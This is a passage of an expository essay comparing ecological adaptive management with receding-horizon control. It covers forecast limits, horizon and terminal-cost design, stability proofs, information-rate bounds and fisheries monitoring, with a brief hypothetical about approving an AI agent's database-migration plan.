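# Adaptive Management and Receding-Horizon Replanning When Foresight Is Limited

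## Plans, policies and the limits of prediction

Adaptive management manages a natural resource, such as a fish stock or a forest, through repeated decisions, monitoring and revision, with learning as an explicit aim. Ecologists gave it that name in the 1970s. Receding-horizon control, which engineers also call model predictive control, dates from the 1960s and is used to run machines and industrial plants. A computer plans for a limited period ahead, carries out only the first step, measures the result and plans again. In both fields, people must act now on systems whose distant future nobody can forecast well enough to fix every action in advance. People who approve plans drawn up by AI systems are starting to face the same difficulty.

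### Why forecasts lose value with distance

Suppose a forecaster measures today's temperatures with an error of 0.1 degrees, can tolerate an error of 3.2 degrees, and works with weather in which small errors double every two days. The error reaches the tolerable limit after five doublings, or ten days. Instruments a thousand times as accurate would add about 20 days, because a factor of a thousand is almost exactly ten doublings (2^10 = 1,024). An initial error e grows to e × 2^(t/d) after t days, where d is the doubling time, and it reaches the tolerance E when t = d × log2(E/e). *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) gives the equivalent formula for chaotic systems in general. Because the forecast time depends on the logarithm of the accuracy, every further 20 days requires instruments about a thousand times more accurate again.

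Two days is a rough figure for how long forecast errors take to double. Lorenz (1972), in his talk *Predictability*, estimated about three days for errors in large weather patterns. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports 33 to 37 hours for several AI weather models. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) reports a few minutes for structures the size of a thunderstorm.

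That dependence on size makes the 20-day estimate too long. Lorenz argued that errors in the positions of individual clouds, which double in hours or less, disturb the larger weather pattern within a day or so and then grow as if they had started there. Palmer (2024) illustrates the argument in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* with a weather model that is accurate for seven days. Halving the size of its grid cells adds only three and a half days, because errors in the newly visible small structures grow twice as fast. Each further halving adds half as much time as the one before, so even an infinitely fine grid would be accurate for no more than 14 days.

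Simulations also show that the gain is small. Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022), in *The transition from practical to intrinsic predictability of midlatitude weather*, simulated 12 real weather situations, reducing the uncertainty in the starting state step by step to a thousandth of its present size. The thousandfold reduction added four to five days of predictability, a quarter of what the simple formula predicts, and nearly all of that gain came from the first tenfold reduction.

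Researchers disagree about whether weather prediction has a hard limit near two weeks. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting states fed to GraphCast, an AI weather model, and obtained forecasts that kept some skill for 33 days. They tuned those states using the weather that followed, so they showed that good starting states exist but left open whether anyone could find one in time to use it. The same states improved a different AI model's forecasts much less, which suggests that part of the tuning made up for GraphCast's faults.

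AI models can't settle the dispute by themselves either. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested six of them, and none reproduced the rapid growth of tiny errors in a physically consistent way. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. Leaving them out also seems to help the forecasts. When they ran an AI model in hourly steps, its error growth was more realistic than in the daily-step version, but its forecasts stayed skilful for only 2 days, compared with 9.3 for the daily version. The dispute has changed little for planners so far. Skilful forecasts of a particular day's weather extend about ten days ahead, according to *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?*, and the AI models have a similar range.

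Some quantities remain predictable for longer than others. Lorenz suggested that weekly average temperature and total weekly rainfall might be among them, so a plan that depends on averages can cover a longer period than one that depends on the order of events.

The weather figures should not be applied to ecosystems, which have no established doubling time for forecast errors. Ecosystem forecasts also fail for additional reasons. In *Large-Scale Management Experiments and Learning by Doing*, Walters and Holling (1990) list sparse data, limited knowledge of the processes at work, and the fact that managing a system changes it, whereas forecasting the weather does not change the weather.

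When forecast errors grow exponentially, repeated measurement keeps them small more easily than better instruments do. If errors double every two days and the forecaster takes a new reading every two days with the old 0.1-degree instruments, the error never exceeds 0.2 degrees. To do as well on day 20 from a single reading on day 0, the forecaster would need instruments about 500 times as accurate. But new readings help only someone who is still free to act on them.

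### Trajectories and policies

A trajectory is a fixed sequence of actions, u(0), u(1), …, u(T), all chosen at the start, together with the states they are predicted to produce. For example, a gardener chooses a trajectory by setting a sprinkler on 1 June to run for 20 minutes every morning until the end of August, expecting this to keep the soil moist. The sprinkler will run even during a thunderstorm and will not run longer in a heatwave.

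A feedback policy, or "policy" for short, is a rule for choosing the next action based on what has been observed so far. The action at step k is u(k) = π(y(0), …, y(k)), where π is the policy and y(k) is the observation at step k. A gardener who feels the soil each morning and waters only if it is dry is following a policy. On 1 June the gardener already has a rule for watering on 10 August, but cannot say how much water the lawn will get that day.

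Engineers say the sprinkler runs in open loop, without corrections from new observations, and the gardener works in closed loop. The difference matters only because of disturbances, meaning anything that moves the system and that the model did not predict. With a perfect model and no disturbances, one could use the gardener's rule in June to work out every watering until August and program the sprinkler with that schedule.

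A trajectory is a special case of a policy, one whose actions don't depend on observations. The best available policy therefore does at least as well as the best available trajectory, as long as observing uses no resources. A bad policy can do worse than a trajectory, as when a gardener misreads the soil and overwaters a lawn that a timer would have kept alive.

A policy can also use forecasts as observations. Palmer describes how disaster relief agencies used to wait for an extreme weather event before sending food, medicine and shelter. Now they set a threshold probability in advance and send the supplies if the forecast probability exceeds it, without knowing beforehand when or whether that will happen.

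### Two traditions

The ecologists turned to policies because prediction had disappointed them. *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (Holling, Bazykin and colleagues, 1978) addresses environmental impact assessment as agencies then practised it. Developers designed a pipeline or a dam, and environmental specialists reviewed the finished design, often relying on long surveys of the site's plants, animals and soils. Holling and colleagues objected that such surveys describe what a system is doing but seldom indicate what it would do under changed conditions.

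*Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (Holling, 1978) lists twelve "myths" behind environmental assessment. One is that a development programme is a fixed set of actions that will not need extensive revision once it is in place. In its contributors' experience, unexpected effects led to corrections, which led to further spending and commitments. Another myth is that assessment should aim to eliminate uncertainty, which the book calls "delusory and often counterproductive". The book recommends using environmental knowledge from the start of the design and continuing to use it to shape the project after construction. It also aims to make trial and error workable again. For this, a failed trial must leave someone to learn from it and must not change the environment irreversibly, and the experimenter must be willing to start again.

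Walters and Hilborn (1978), in *Ecological Optimization and Adaptive Management*, wrote that managers can rarely predict even the short-term effects of major interventions. They observed that fisheries managers usually built a model from the best available estimates, treated it as exact, and then acted a little more cautiously than it recommended. When this failed, nobody treated the failure as a test of the model. They wrote that "we bury our mistakes instead of learning from them." Their remedies came largely from control theory. In *Adaptive Control of Fishing Systems*, Walters and Hilborn (1975) had combined statistical estimation with optimisation over time to work out how to vary harvest rates so as to learn more about a stock, an early case of what ecologists now call active learning. In 1978 they reported that no one had yet managed a real population for a sustained period by consistently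 applying any of the analyses they reviewed.

Engineers had the idea for model predictive control before computers were fast enough for it to have much effect. Grüne, in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, credits Propoi with first presenting the method in 1963 and notes that others reinvented it several times that decade. Engineers applied it successfully to chemical process control in the 1970s, because chemical plants change slowly enough for a computer to finish planning before the next decision is due. In each round, the computer works out an entire open-loop plan and uses only its first action. Although each plan is a trajectory, the first actions together form a feedback policy.

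Williams (2011), in *Adaptive management of natural resources*, describes a later, more orderly form of the ecologists' loop, with a set-up phase followed by repeated rounds of decision, monitoring and assessment. The table compares it with the basic engineering loop.

| | Adaptive management | Receding-horizon control |
|---|---|---|
| Who plans | Managers and stakeholders, typically with scientists | A computer, solving a problem that engineers have set up |
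| What they measure | The condition of the resource and its response to past actions | The current state of the plant |
| How often | At each decision point; for a harvest, often once a year | At every sampling instant; in a process plant, often minutes or seconds apart |
| What may change each round | The next action, from an agreed set of options, and the confidence placed in each competing model | The next action and the whole plan behind it |
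| What may change less often | Objectives, options, models and the monitoring itself | Nothing in the basic scheme: goal, model and limits stay fixed |

The groups differ in the bottom row because they trust their models to different degrees. Grüne's basic scheme assumes that the model is close enough to the real plant that the mismatch doesn't matter. Williams assumes that managers do not yet know which of several models is right, and designs the loop partly to find out. This affects how much people can approve in advance. Accepting the goal, model and limits of a basic receding-horizon controller means accepting the complete policy, since every later action follows from those choices and the measurements. Initial approval of an adaptive management programme covers less, because people remain free to reconsider the rule itself.

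Both traditions still rely on prediction. A receding-horizon controller forecasts to the end of its horizon in every round. In adaptive management, managers use models to forecast what each option would do, and they learn by comparing those forecasts with what monitoring finds. Williams treats this as part of what separates the method from trying something else whenever the last thing fails. Both methods shorten the forecast on which each commitment rests. If someone remakes a 30-day plan every morning, the forecast for day 30 may influence today's action, but it does not commit anyone to an action on day 30.

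Some commitments, such as building a dam, cannot be divided into small steps, and replanning afterwards cannot shorten the forecast that justified them. Holling and colleagues noticed a milder version of the problem, in which an error is physically reversible but so much money and prestige has gone into the project that nobody will reverse it. The case for policies over trajectories is therefore strongest where actions are small, frequent and reversible.

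### The predicted course or the rule

Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer by itself, to move its appointment records to a new database over a weekend. The agent submits a plan of 40 steps, with the expected result of each, for a member of staff to approve. If she checks only that the steps are in a sensible order and the expected results are plausible, and step 6 then fails, the agent will do something she hasn't reviewed. She could instead ask what the agent will check after each step, and which findings will make it retry, restore the old records, or stop and call her.

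Anyone in her position has to decide whether to judge the predicted course of events or the rule for responding to them. Holling and colleagues raised a similar issue when they objected to one-off reviews of finished designs, though they were thinking of pipelines and forests. Error growth is a reason to prefer judging the rule, at least for long tasks in which mistakes compound, because the late steps of a plan rest on the weakest forecasts. The reviewer may study step 38 carefully when it will never happen. But she can read all 40 steps in a few minutes and know exactly what she has agreed to. A rule also covers situations that neither she nor the agent has thought of, and by approving it she accepts whatever the agent does in them.

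## How receding-horizon control works

Under receding-horizon control, the member of hospital staff who prefers to judge the agent's rule would have no written rule to read. She would have to judge it through the model, objective and limits that engineers give the computer.

### One round of planning

The model x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) predicts the next state from the present state and action. The stage cost ℓ(x, u) is the penalty for being in state x and taking action u for one step. The terminal cost V(x) is added at the end of the horizon to represent everything that happens afterward. With a horizon of N steps, each round runs as follows.

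1. Measure the current state, x(0).
2. Find the actions u(0), …, u(N−1) that minimise ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + … + ℓ(x(N−1), u(N−1)) + V(x(N)), considering only plans that the model predicts will stay within the limits.
3. Carry out u(0).
4. At the next step, go back to 1.

*Model Predictive Control* (Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl, 2017) works through an example small enough to solve by hand. The state x is a single number, the target is zero, and each action u is a number between −1 and 1 that is added to the state. The stage cost is ½(x² + u²), the terminal cost is ½x², and the horizon is two steps. From x = 10, the plan with the lowest total cost is to subtract 1 twice. The computer subtracts 1 once, measures the new state as 9, and plans again.

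Solving the problem for every possible starting state gives a formula for the first action, which is the controller's feedback policy. If x lies between −5/3 and 5/3, the action is −0.6x. Otherwise it is a full step of 1 towards zero. The computer never uses this formula, but it gets the same action each time it solves the minimisation. Keviczky (2006), in *Receding Horizon Control*, calls the policy implicit when it is computed this way and explicit when it is written as a formula.

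Explicit policies are rare because they have to cover every state. A table for a plant with ten variables, each recorded at 100 levels, would need 10^20 entries. Solving the planning problem only for the plant's current state is far easier, and Rawlings and colleagues regard this as the method's great advantage. The drawback for a reviewer is that the planning problem itself is the only complete statement of the policy.

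The plans are a poor guide to the actions the planner will take. From x = 1, the two-step planner plans to apply −0.6 and then −0.2, which would take the state to 0.4 and then 0.2. It applies −0.6 and reaches 0.4 as predicted. It then makes a new plan that looks one step further ahead and starts with −0.24, so the state goes to 0.16 instead of 0.2. The planner departed from its first plan even though the model was perfect and there were no disturbances.

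A reviewer also can't always learn the policy by trying a few states and estimating the actions between them. Rawlings and colleagues give a two-variable nonlinear example in which the first action jumps as the starting state moves smoothly around a circle. They show that such jumps cannot occur when the model and limits are linear and each planning problem has only one best plan.

### What a short horizon leaves out

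Suppose an action lowers the total reward by 10 now and raises it by 1 in every later step, and the planner can take it only once. With a horizon of eight steps, the planner counts the loss of 10 and seven gains of 1, so acting looks 3 worse than not acting. It gets the same result at each step, so it never acts. Over 100 steps, it misses the net gain of 99 − 10 = 89 from acting at the first step.

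Replanning can't help in this example, however often it happens, because new measurements correct a planner when something unexpected occurs, and every eight-step forecast was right. The planner errs by leaving out what happens after the eighth step, and no measurement taken along the way would reveal that. A horizon of 12 steps would fix the error, because 11 returns exceed the cost.

A terminal cost would also fix this. The planner would subtract a credit from the cost of any plan that takes the action by the end of the horizon. The accurate credit at the first step is 92, the number of returns still to come after the eighth step, but any credit above 3 makes the planner act at once.

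Setting the credit requires a judgement about the far future, because the credit is worth including only if the returns continue beyond the eight steps that the forecast covers. Suppose that after each return there is a fixed chance that the returns stop for good. If the chance is 5%, the action brings in about 20 in total, which is more than the 10 it uses up. If the chance is 15%, it brings in only about 7. Whoever sets the credit is judging which chance is more realistic. A fixed credit is also too high near the end, since at step 95 the planner would still give up 10 for five returns.

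A short horizon can cause worse problems than a missed gain. In the system x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k), any deviation x from the target doubles at each step unless an action u corrects it. The stage cost is x² + u², with no terminal cost and no limits on x or u. The table shows the resulting policy for each horizon.

| Horizon | Action | Next deviation | Total cost above the lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
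| 1 | 0 | 2x | Unlimited |
| 2 | −x | x | Unlimited |
| 3 | −1.5x | 0.5x | 2.3% |
| 4 | −1.6x | 0.4x | 0.05% |
| 5 | −1.615x | 0.385x | 0.001% |

With a horizon of one step, the planner does nothing, because acting adds a penalty now and improves only the next state, which the planner does not count. The deviation therefore grows without limit. With a horizon of two, the planner keeps the deviation constant forever, and each new plan tolerates it for just one more step.

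With a terminal cost of 4.236x², even a horizon of one gives the best possible policy, because 4.236x² is the lowest total cost of bringing a deviation x back to zero. Keviczky notes that this minimum cost would always be the ideal terminal cost, but that anyone who knew it would have no need to plan. In practice, engineers use an approximate terminal cost, a longer horizon, or both.

### The standard stability argument

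According to Nikolaou's *Model Predictive Controllers*, engineers used these controllers in industry for almost two decades before anyone published a rigorous proof that they are stable when limits apply. A stable system approaches its target and keeps small deviations small. The usual reference for the proof is *Constrained model predictive control* by Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues (2000), which Grüne describes as probably the first paper to develop the conditions systematically.

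The argument depends on having a fallback. Engineers choose a region around the target, the terminal set, and require every plan to end inside it. They also choose a simple rule, the terminal controller κ, which respects the limits inside the terminal set and never takes the system out of it. The computer need not ever apply this rule. It has to exist, and the terminal cost has to match it in the following way. At every state x in the terminal set,

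V(f(x, κ(x))) ≤ V(x) − ℓ(x, κ(x)).

Each step under the terminal controller lowers the terminal cost V by at least the stage cost of that step. Adding this up over all later steps shows that V(x) must be at least the total cost of following the terminal controller for ever from state x.

Suppose the computer has found its best plan, with actions u(0), …, u(N−1) and predicted states ending at x(N), inside the terminal set. It carries out u(0). If the model is exact, the system arrives at x(1). From there, the remaining N−1 actions followed by one step of the terminal controller form a plan that stays within the limits and ends inside the terminal set. So if the first planning problem has a solution, every later one does too, a property called recursive feasibility. Without it, a controller could follow its plans correctly and still reach a state from which no permitted plan exists.

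The patched plan also shows that the cost falls. Compared with the old plan, it no longer includes ℓ(x(0), u(0)), which the system has already incurred. It adds one stage cost at the far end and replaces the old terminal cost with a new one, and by the inequality above those two changes together add nothing or less. The new best plan costs no more than the patched plan. Writing J(x) for the cost of the best plan from x,

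J(x(1)) ≤ J(x(0)) − ℓ(x(0), u(0)).

Since J cannot fall below zero, the stage costs must shrink towards zero. If the stage cost is zero only at the target and grows with distance from it, the system must approach the target.

Adding up the same inequality over time shows that the total cost the system will ever incur is at most the cost of the first plan. Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer (2023) state this performance bound in *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation*. Anyone approving such a system can therefore treat the first plan's cost as a ceiling, even though the system will probably not follow that plan's trajectory. The ceiling may be high, since Grüne points out that with a short horizon, J can be considerably larger than the lowest achievable cost.

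The proof assumes that the model is exact, that the state is known, and that the first planning problem has a solution. It also needs some technical conditions, including continuity and a guarantee that small deviations take little effort to correct. Rawlings and colleagues show that the system still converges without the best plan, as long as the computer either adopts a plan that scores at least as well as the patched one or keeps the patched one. Close to the target, the plan must also meet an extra condition, which the terminal controller can always satisfy.

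The stage cost can also be too narrow if it penalizes only what the sensors measure, because a hidden variable could then drift while the measured ones look fine. Rawlings and colleagues recover the guarantee by assuming that whenever the measured variables and the actions settle to zero, the hidden variables do too. *Receding horizon control with sensor-induced positive semidefinite state penalization* (2026) proves stability for one class of these costs and compares the resulting cost with the infinite-horizon optimum.

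Disturbances undermine the first assumption because the system no longer arrives where the patched plan starts. They can push the system into a state from which no permitted plan exists. Robust versions of the method guard against this by planning with safety margins.

*Model predictive control of linear systems with preview information* (Baldivieso Monasterios and Trodden, 2019) shows that adding disturbance forecasts directly to the model breaks the proof. Under a steady disturbance, the system can no longer rest at the original target, and the terminal controller may no longer keep it inside the terminal set. The paper repairs the proof by shifting the costs and the terminal set to the resting point implied by the last value in the forecast. The system then settles into a region around the original target, whose size depends on how much the forecast may change from one round to the next.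 In the paper's examples, the repaired controller could start from a wider range of states than one that ignored the forecasts.

Terminal sets also have a practical drawback. Engineers usually build one by approximating the system near its target with a linear model, and that approximation may hold only in a small region. A short plan can't reach a small region from far away, so the controller has no permitted plan from many starting states. Rawlings and colleagues describe a way around this, in which engineers drop the requirement to end inside the terminal set and multiply the terminal cost by a large factor. The best plan then still ends inside the set from a range of starting states, and that range grows with the factor.

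### How much horizon is enough

Many controllers have no terminal cost or terminal set, so their performance depends heavily on the length of the horizon. In the table above, each step of horizon beyond the third cuts the excess cost by a factor of nearly 50, which means the excess cost shrinks roughly exponentially as the horizon grows.

This pattern extends beyond the toy example. *Mean-Square Stability of Continuous-Time Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2025) proves that the cost comes exponentially close to the optimum for linear systems with random noise and quadratic costs, as long as the model is exact, including its description of the noise. The theorem guarantees stability either with a suitable terminal cost, which loosens the requirements on the horizon, or with a horizon much longer than the part of each plan that the controller carries out, which loosens the requirements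 on the terminal cost. Engineers can therefore choose, to some extent, between estimating the costs beyond the horizon and simulating further ahead.

For nonlinear systems, Grüne gives a test that uses no terminal conditions. Suppose that from any state, the cost of the best plan is at most M times the smallest possible stage cost in that state, whatever the horizon. M is large when putting things right costs a lot compared with leaving them alone for one more step. The test then yields a number,

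α = 1 − (M−1)^N / (M^(N−1) − (M−1)^(N−1)).

If α is positive, the system converges, and its total cost is at most 1/α times the lowest possible. As the horizon N grows, α approaches 1. The formula gives a minimum horizon of 3 for M = 2, 23 for M = 10, and 60 for M = 20.

The delayed-return example fits this description if each step without the return counts as a cost of 1. Waiting then costs 1 a step, and acting costs 11, which is the payment of 10 plus 1 for the step in which the planner makes it. So M is 11, and the formula guarantees that the planner will act if its horizon is at least 27, though 12 is enough. In the doubling example, Grüne's method guarantees convergence only from six steps, even with a separate, tighter bound for each horizon, whereas the table shows convergence from three. Because the test is conservative, a horizon that fails it may still be long enough.

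Another way to satisfy such tests is to replan less often. *Analysis of Unconstrained Nonlinear MPC Schemes with Time Varying Control Horizons* (2012) finds that the horizon needed for a guarantee grows much more slowly with M if the controller carries out half of each plan before replanning. In a worked example in *Reducing the Prediction Horizon in NMPC* (2011), a controller that applied one action per plan needed a horizon of 25 steps to guarantee the required performance, and applying more actions from each plan could shorten that considerably. The two-step planner in the doubling example suggests why: each plan left the correction for later, and replanning postponed it again. But these results assume an exact model without disturbances. In a real plant, carrying out half a plan means running in open loop for that long, so the controller can't respond to disturbances until it replans.

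### Costs that do not track a target

The stability proof assumes that the stage cost measures distance from a target. Many organisations would rather minimise spending, fuel use or effort, so engineers put that economic cost directly into the planning problem, an approach called economic model predictive control. Rawlings and colleagues show that if every plan must end at a chosen steady operating point, the long-run average cost is no higher than the cost of staying at that point. The system may not settle there, however, because for some nonlinear systems an oscillation has a lower average cost than any steady state. A controller that minimises cost will then move the system away from a steady state that would have been stable if left alone.

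Grüne and Zanon (2026), in *Stabilization of strictly pre-dissipative nonlinear receding horizon control by terminal costs*, ask how simple a terminal cost can be and still stabilise such a system. Their first example is the doubling system again, but with a stage cost of u², which penalises only control effort. Without a terminal cost, the planner does nothing and the deviation keeps doubling. This happens with any horizon, even an infinite one, because doing nothing always has zero cost.

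Adding a terminal cost of ax² stabilises the system for any a above zero, given a long enough horizon. With a = 0.1, a planner with a horizon of one multiplies the deviation by 1.82 at each step. The factor falls to 1.47 with a horizon of two, 0.97 with three and 0.65 with four, and approaches 0.5 for long horizons.

A little algebra shows how one number at the end of the plan can have this effect. In this system, for any state and action,

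u² + (2x + u)² − x² = 2(u + x)² + x².

Since 2x + u is the next state, summing this over the horizon cancels all the squared states except the first and last. Total effort plus x(N)² therefore equals x(0)², which the planner can't change, plus the sum of 2(u + x)² + x² over the steps. So a planner that minimizes effort plus this penalty on its final deviation makes the same choices as one that penalizes deviation at every step. The terminal cost here adds an aim that the stage cost left out, which is to keep the deviation small. It doesn't estimate later effort, because a planner that does nothing will never make any.

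The general result uses the same idea. Grüne and Zanon look for a function λ that assigns a value to each state so that, when changes in λ are included in the cost, every departure from the best steady state increases that cost. In the example, λ(x) = −x² works. If the terminal cost plus λ never falls below some fixed level, then under further technical conditions the system settles near the best steady state, and a longer horizon brings it closer. If this sum is also smallest exactly at the best steady state, and some stronger conditions hold, the system converges to that state.

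In a nonlinear example from the paper, the best steady state is about −0.68. With a terminal cost of 2x², which is smallest at zero, the system settles slightly away from that state. Lengthening the horizon from three to five reduces the error but does not remove it. With a terminal cost that has the correct slope at −0.68, the system reaches the best steady state even with a horizon of three.

Hard limits on the state can also stop the deviation from growing, but where the system settles then depends on the limits. Grüne and Zanon simulated the effort-only planner with a horizon of five and required the state to stay within 1, 2 or 3 of zero. The wider the limits, the further from zero the system came to rest, so widening them to give the system more room also makes it less accurate. The planner acts only when its forecast reaches a limit, so with this horizon it does nothing while the deviation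 is less than a sixteenth of the permitted maximum.

### Where the long-range judgement sits

Every receding-horizon controller contains a judgement about what happens after its horizon, and a reviewer needs to find it. It may be in the terminal cost, like the credit in the delayed-return example, or in the terminal set, where engineers have decided which end states are safe to continue from. In a controller with neither, the horizon itself reflects a judgement that nothing later matters enough to change the next action. The judgement can also be in the stage cost, as when a forest plan penalises every tree felled because of what the forest will be worth in 50 years.

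The plan shows little of this. The delayed-return planner's plan lists eight steps in which nothing happens, and its forecast will prove correct. A reviewer who checked the plan against events each week would find no fault in it for all 100 steps.

One way to check a horizon is to lengthen it and see whether the next action changes. This works well in the doubling example, where the action moves from −x to −1.5x to −1.6x and then hardly changes. But in the delayed-return example, horizons of 8, 9 and 10 all give the same wrong answer, and the effort-only planner does so at every horizon. If the action changes, the original horizon was too short to settle it. An unchanged action can mean that the horizon is adequate, that the benefit lies still further off, or that the cost leaves out something the reviewer cares about.

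Varying the terminal cost is often more informative. In the delayed-return example, it shows that the decision depends on whether the credit exceeds 3. The reviewer then has to decide only whether the returns are likely to last long enough to repay the cost, not whether 92 is the right figure. People who know the equipment may be able to judge how long the returns will last.

The hospital's database move involves a similar choice. Copying the old records before starting takes time and helps only if something fails later. An agent that compares plans by their progress over the next few steps will skip the copy each time it replans, unless its instructions give some value to being able to restore the records. The reviewer can check the instructions for this before the weekend starts, because replanning cannot bring back the old records once the agent has overwritten them.

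## What feedback needs from monitoring

The standard stability proof assumes the current state is known, but a fisheries manager may have only a rough estimate of last year's stock. How much this uncertainty matters depends largely on how the system behaves when nobody corrects it.

### What a reading is worth

Take the system

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t),

where x is the deviation from a target, u is the action, and w is a random disturbance with mean zero and variance 1, independent from one step to the next. Without correction, any deviation grows by 20% a step. The system starts on target, and the aim is to keep the variance of x small.

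A fixed plan can do no better than u = 0 throughout, because at the start the expected deviation is zero at every later step. The latest disturbance then contributes 1 to the variance. The one before it has grown by a factor of 1.2 and contributes 1.2² = 1.44, the one before that contributes 1.44², and so on. After ten steps the variance is

1 + 1.44 + … + 1.44^9 = (1.44^10 − 1)/0.44 ≈ 85.

With immediate, exact readings, the controller can apply u(t) = −1.2x(t). This cancels everything except the newest disturbance, so the variance stays at 1.

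Now suppose each reading arrives five steps late. At time t the controller has x(t−5) and a record of its own actions since then, so it can calculate and cancel all of x(t) except the effect of the last five disturbances. A sixth disturbance arrives while the action takes effect, so the variance is 1 + 1.44 + … + 1.44^5 ≈ 18. In general, a controller whose readings arrive d steps late has the same variance as a fixed plan that is d + 1 steps old, but the controller's variance then stops growing.

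The table compares this system with one that has 0.5 in place of 1.2, so that deviations halve on their own at each step.

| What the controller receives | Variance, growth factor 1.2 | Variance, growth factor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, after 10 steps | 85 | 1.33 |
| Nothing, after 20 steps | 3,338 | 1.33 |
| Exact readings, five steps late | 18 | 1.33 |
| Immediate readings with error variance 10 | 6.9 | 1.28 |
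| Immediate, exact readings | 1 | 1 |

In the self-stabilising system, the variance under a fixed plan never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.25) = 1.33. Perfect feedback removes a quarter of that, and feedback that arrives five steps late removes almost nothing. If monitoring is expensive, a fixed plan may be the better choice, even though the disturbances are just as unpredictable as in the unstable system.

### The data-rate theorem

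The data-rate theorem from control theory gives the minimum information needed to stabilise an unstable linear system. Observations must carry more bits per step than the sum of log2|λ| over the system's unstable growth factors λ, those with |λ| > 1. For the system above, the threshold is log2 1.2 ≈ 0.26 bits per step, or one yes-or-no answer about every four steps, which is how long a deviation takes to double. For a system with growth factors of 1.2, 1.5 and 0.5, the threshold is log2 1.2 + log2 1.5 ≈ 0.85 bits per step, because the stable part adds nothing.

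Suppose the controller's information narrows x to an interval of length L. One step later the interval is 1.2L long. An action shifts the interval but cannot shorten it. A report of R bits can distinguish 2^R cases, so in the worst case it leaves an interval at least 1.2L/2^R long. If 2^R is less than 1.2, the interval grows without limit, and disturbances widen it further.

*How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a version for noisy sensors by tracking uncertainty in a similar way, measured as entropy. Each step adds the log2 of the growth factors, and each observation subtracts the information it carries. The action subtracts nothing, because the controller already has a record of what it did. The bound therefore holds for every estimator and every controller. A planner can sometimes act to make later readings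 more informative, but the information must still come through those readings.

*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) shows that one yes-or-no answer per step is enough to stabilise a system with a single growth factor between 1 and 2. If no disturbance is larger than 1, the answer only has to report whether x is above or below its target of zero. With a growth factor of 1.2, this eventually keeps x within 2.5 of the target, whereas exact readings would keep it within 1. When larger disturbances can occur, the controller occasionally uses an answer to check whether x has left the expected range, and widens its search if it has.

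Good performance requires a higher information rate than stability alone. *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information* (2015) shows that the minimum rate for stability does not depend on the disturbances, but the rate needed for a given level of performance does. According to an equation that Li and colleagues give for noisy sensors like those in the table, readings with an error variance of 10 carry 0.38 bits per step, and they keep the variance of x at 6.9. With an error variance of 100, the readings carry 0.28 bits, still just above the minimum for stability, but the variance of x is 47, and the system remains stable only because x drifts far enough for even a poor sensor to detect it.

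The theorem applies to linear systems, so it does not give the number of bits needed to manage a forest. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) warns that the corresponding formula for a nonlinear system is not automatically the threshold for controlling it. The theorem's comparison between how fast uncertainty grows and how fast measurements reduce it is still useful. If uncertainty grows faster, better planning will not help.

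### Measuring in the field

Ecologists rarely get measurements as good as an engineer's. Parma, Amarasekare and colleagues (1998), in *What Can Adaptive Management Do for Our Fish, Forests, Food, and Biodiversity?*, consider observation error the biggest obstacle to learning in most cases. They report that errors above 30% are not uncommon in estimates of fish stocks, even when nobody has found a major fault in the method. Where the data or method turned out to be flawed, errors reached 200%.

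Regular, Skanes and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock in NAFO Divisions 2J3KL*, estimated the 2024 spawning stock of cod off Newfoundland and Labrador at 342,000 tonnes, with a 95% confidence interval from 246,000 to 475,000, which corresponds to a standard error of about 17%. Errors of this size delay the discovery of a decline because they reduce statistical power, the chance that monitoring will detect a real change. Suppose the stock falls by 10% a year and managers receive one such estimate annually, with independent errors. They fit a straight line to the logarithms of the estimates and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm.

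An 80% chance of detecting the decline requires six annual estimates, and by the sixth the stock has fallen by 41%. If the errors are twice as large, it requires ten estimates, and the stock has fallen by 61%. Accepting a 20% risk of a false alarm reduces the number of estimates needed to five and eight, respectively. The choice of a standard of proof therefore also affects how much of the stock may be lost before anyone detects the decline.

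Taking more samples on each survey may not reduce the error much. Myers and Cadigan (1994), in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, found that cod surveys that overestimated three-year-olds usually overestimated four-year-olds in the same year. They suggest that sea conditions or the crew's handling of the net can change how well it catches fish of all ages. Most of the variability in the surveys they analysed came from such shared errors, which do not average out within a single cruise.

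More data cannot correct an indicator that doesn't track what is being managed, either. In the system above, a gauge that always reads 5 too high makes the controller hold x an average of 6 below target, however often it replans. Fisheries scientists face this problem with commercial catch rates, the amount that boats catch for a given effort. Crews can improve their equipment and seek out the places where fish still gather, so catch rates may stay high while the stock falls.

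Monitoring can also stop before it has produced useful results. In the example of a stock falling by 10% a year, a five-year grant would end one survey short of the six needed. Parma and colleagues observe that governments have closed fisheries at great expense to fishing communities without providing enough money to follow the effects closely. They also describe how people released 52 natural enemies of California red scale, a pest of citrus trees, and only the last helped growers. Nobody knows why the first 51 failed. Parma and colleagues attribute the general lack of monitoring in pest control mostly to a shortage of funds.

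The cod surveys off Newfoundland have gaps as well. According to Regular and colleagues, a survey of juvenile cod that began in 1959 stopped in 1964 and did not resume until 1992. Breakdowns on ageing ships left the 2021 survey of the main stock incomplete. In 2022, scientists used the available ship time to calibrate new vessels against the old ones. As a result, they could not update the stock assessment in 2022 or 2023.

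### Northern cod before the moratorium

Northern cod live off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland, and once supported the largest cod fishery in the world. Catches peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, mostly taken by foreign fleets, and fell to about 140,000 by 1978. In 1977 Canada extended its control of fishing to 200 nautical miles from the coast and cut the foreign share. From then on, assessors regularly estimated the stock and calculated how much the fleet could catch at a chosen rate of fishing, and the authorities set a quota. This was a feedback policy. By 1983 the assessors thought the spawning stock had recovered to its target.

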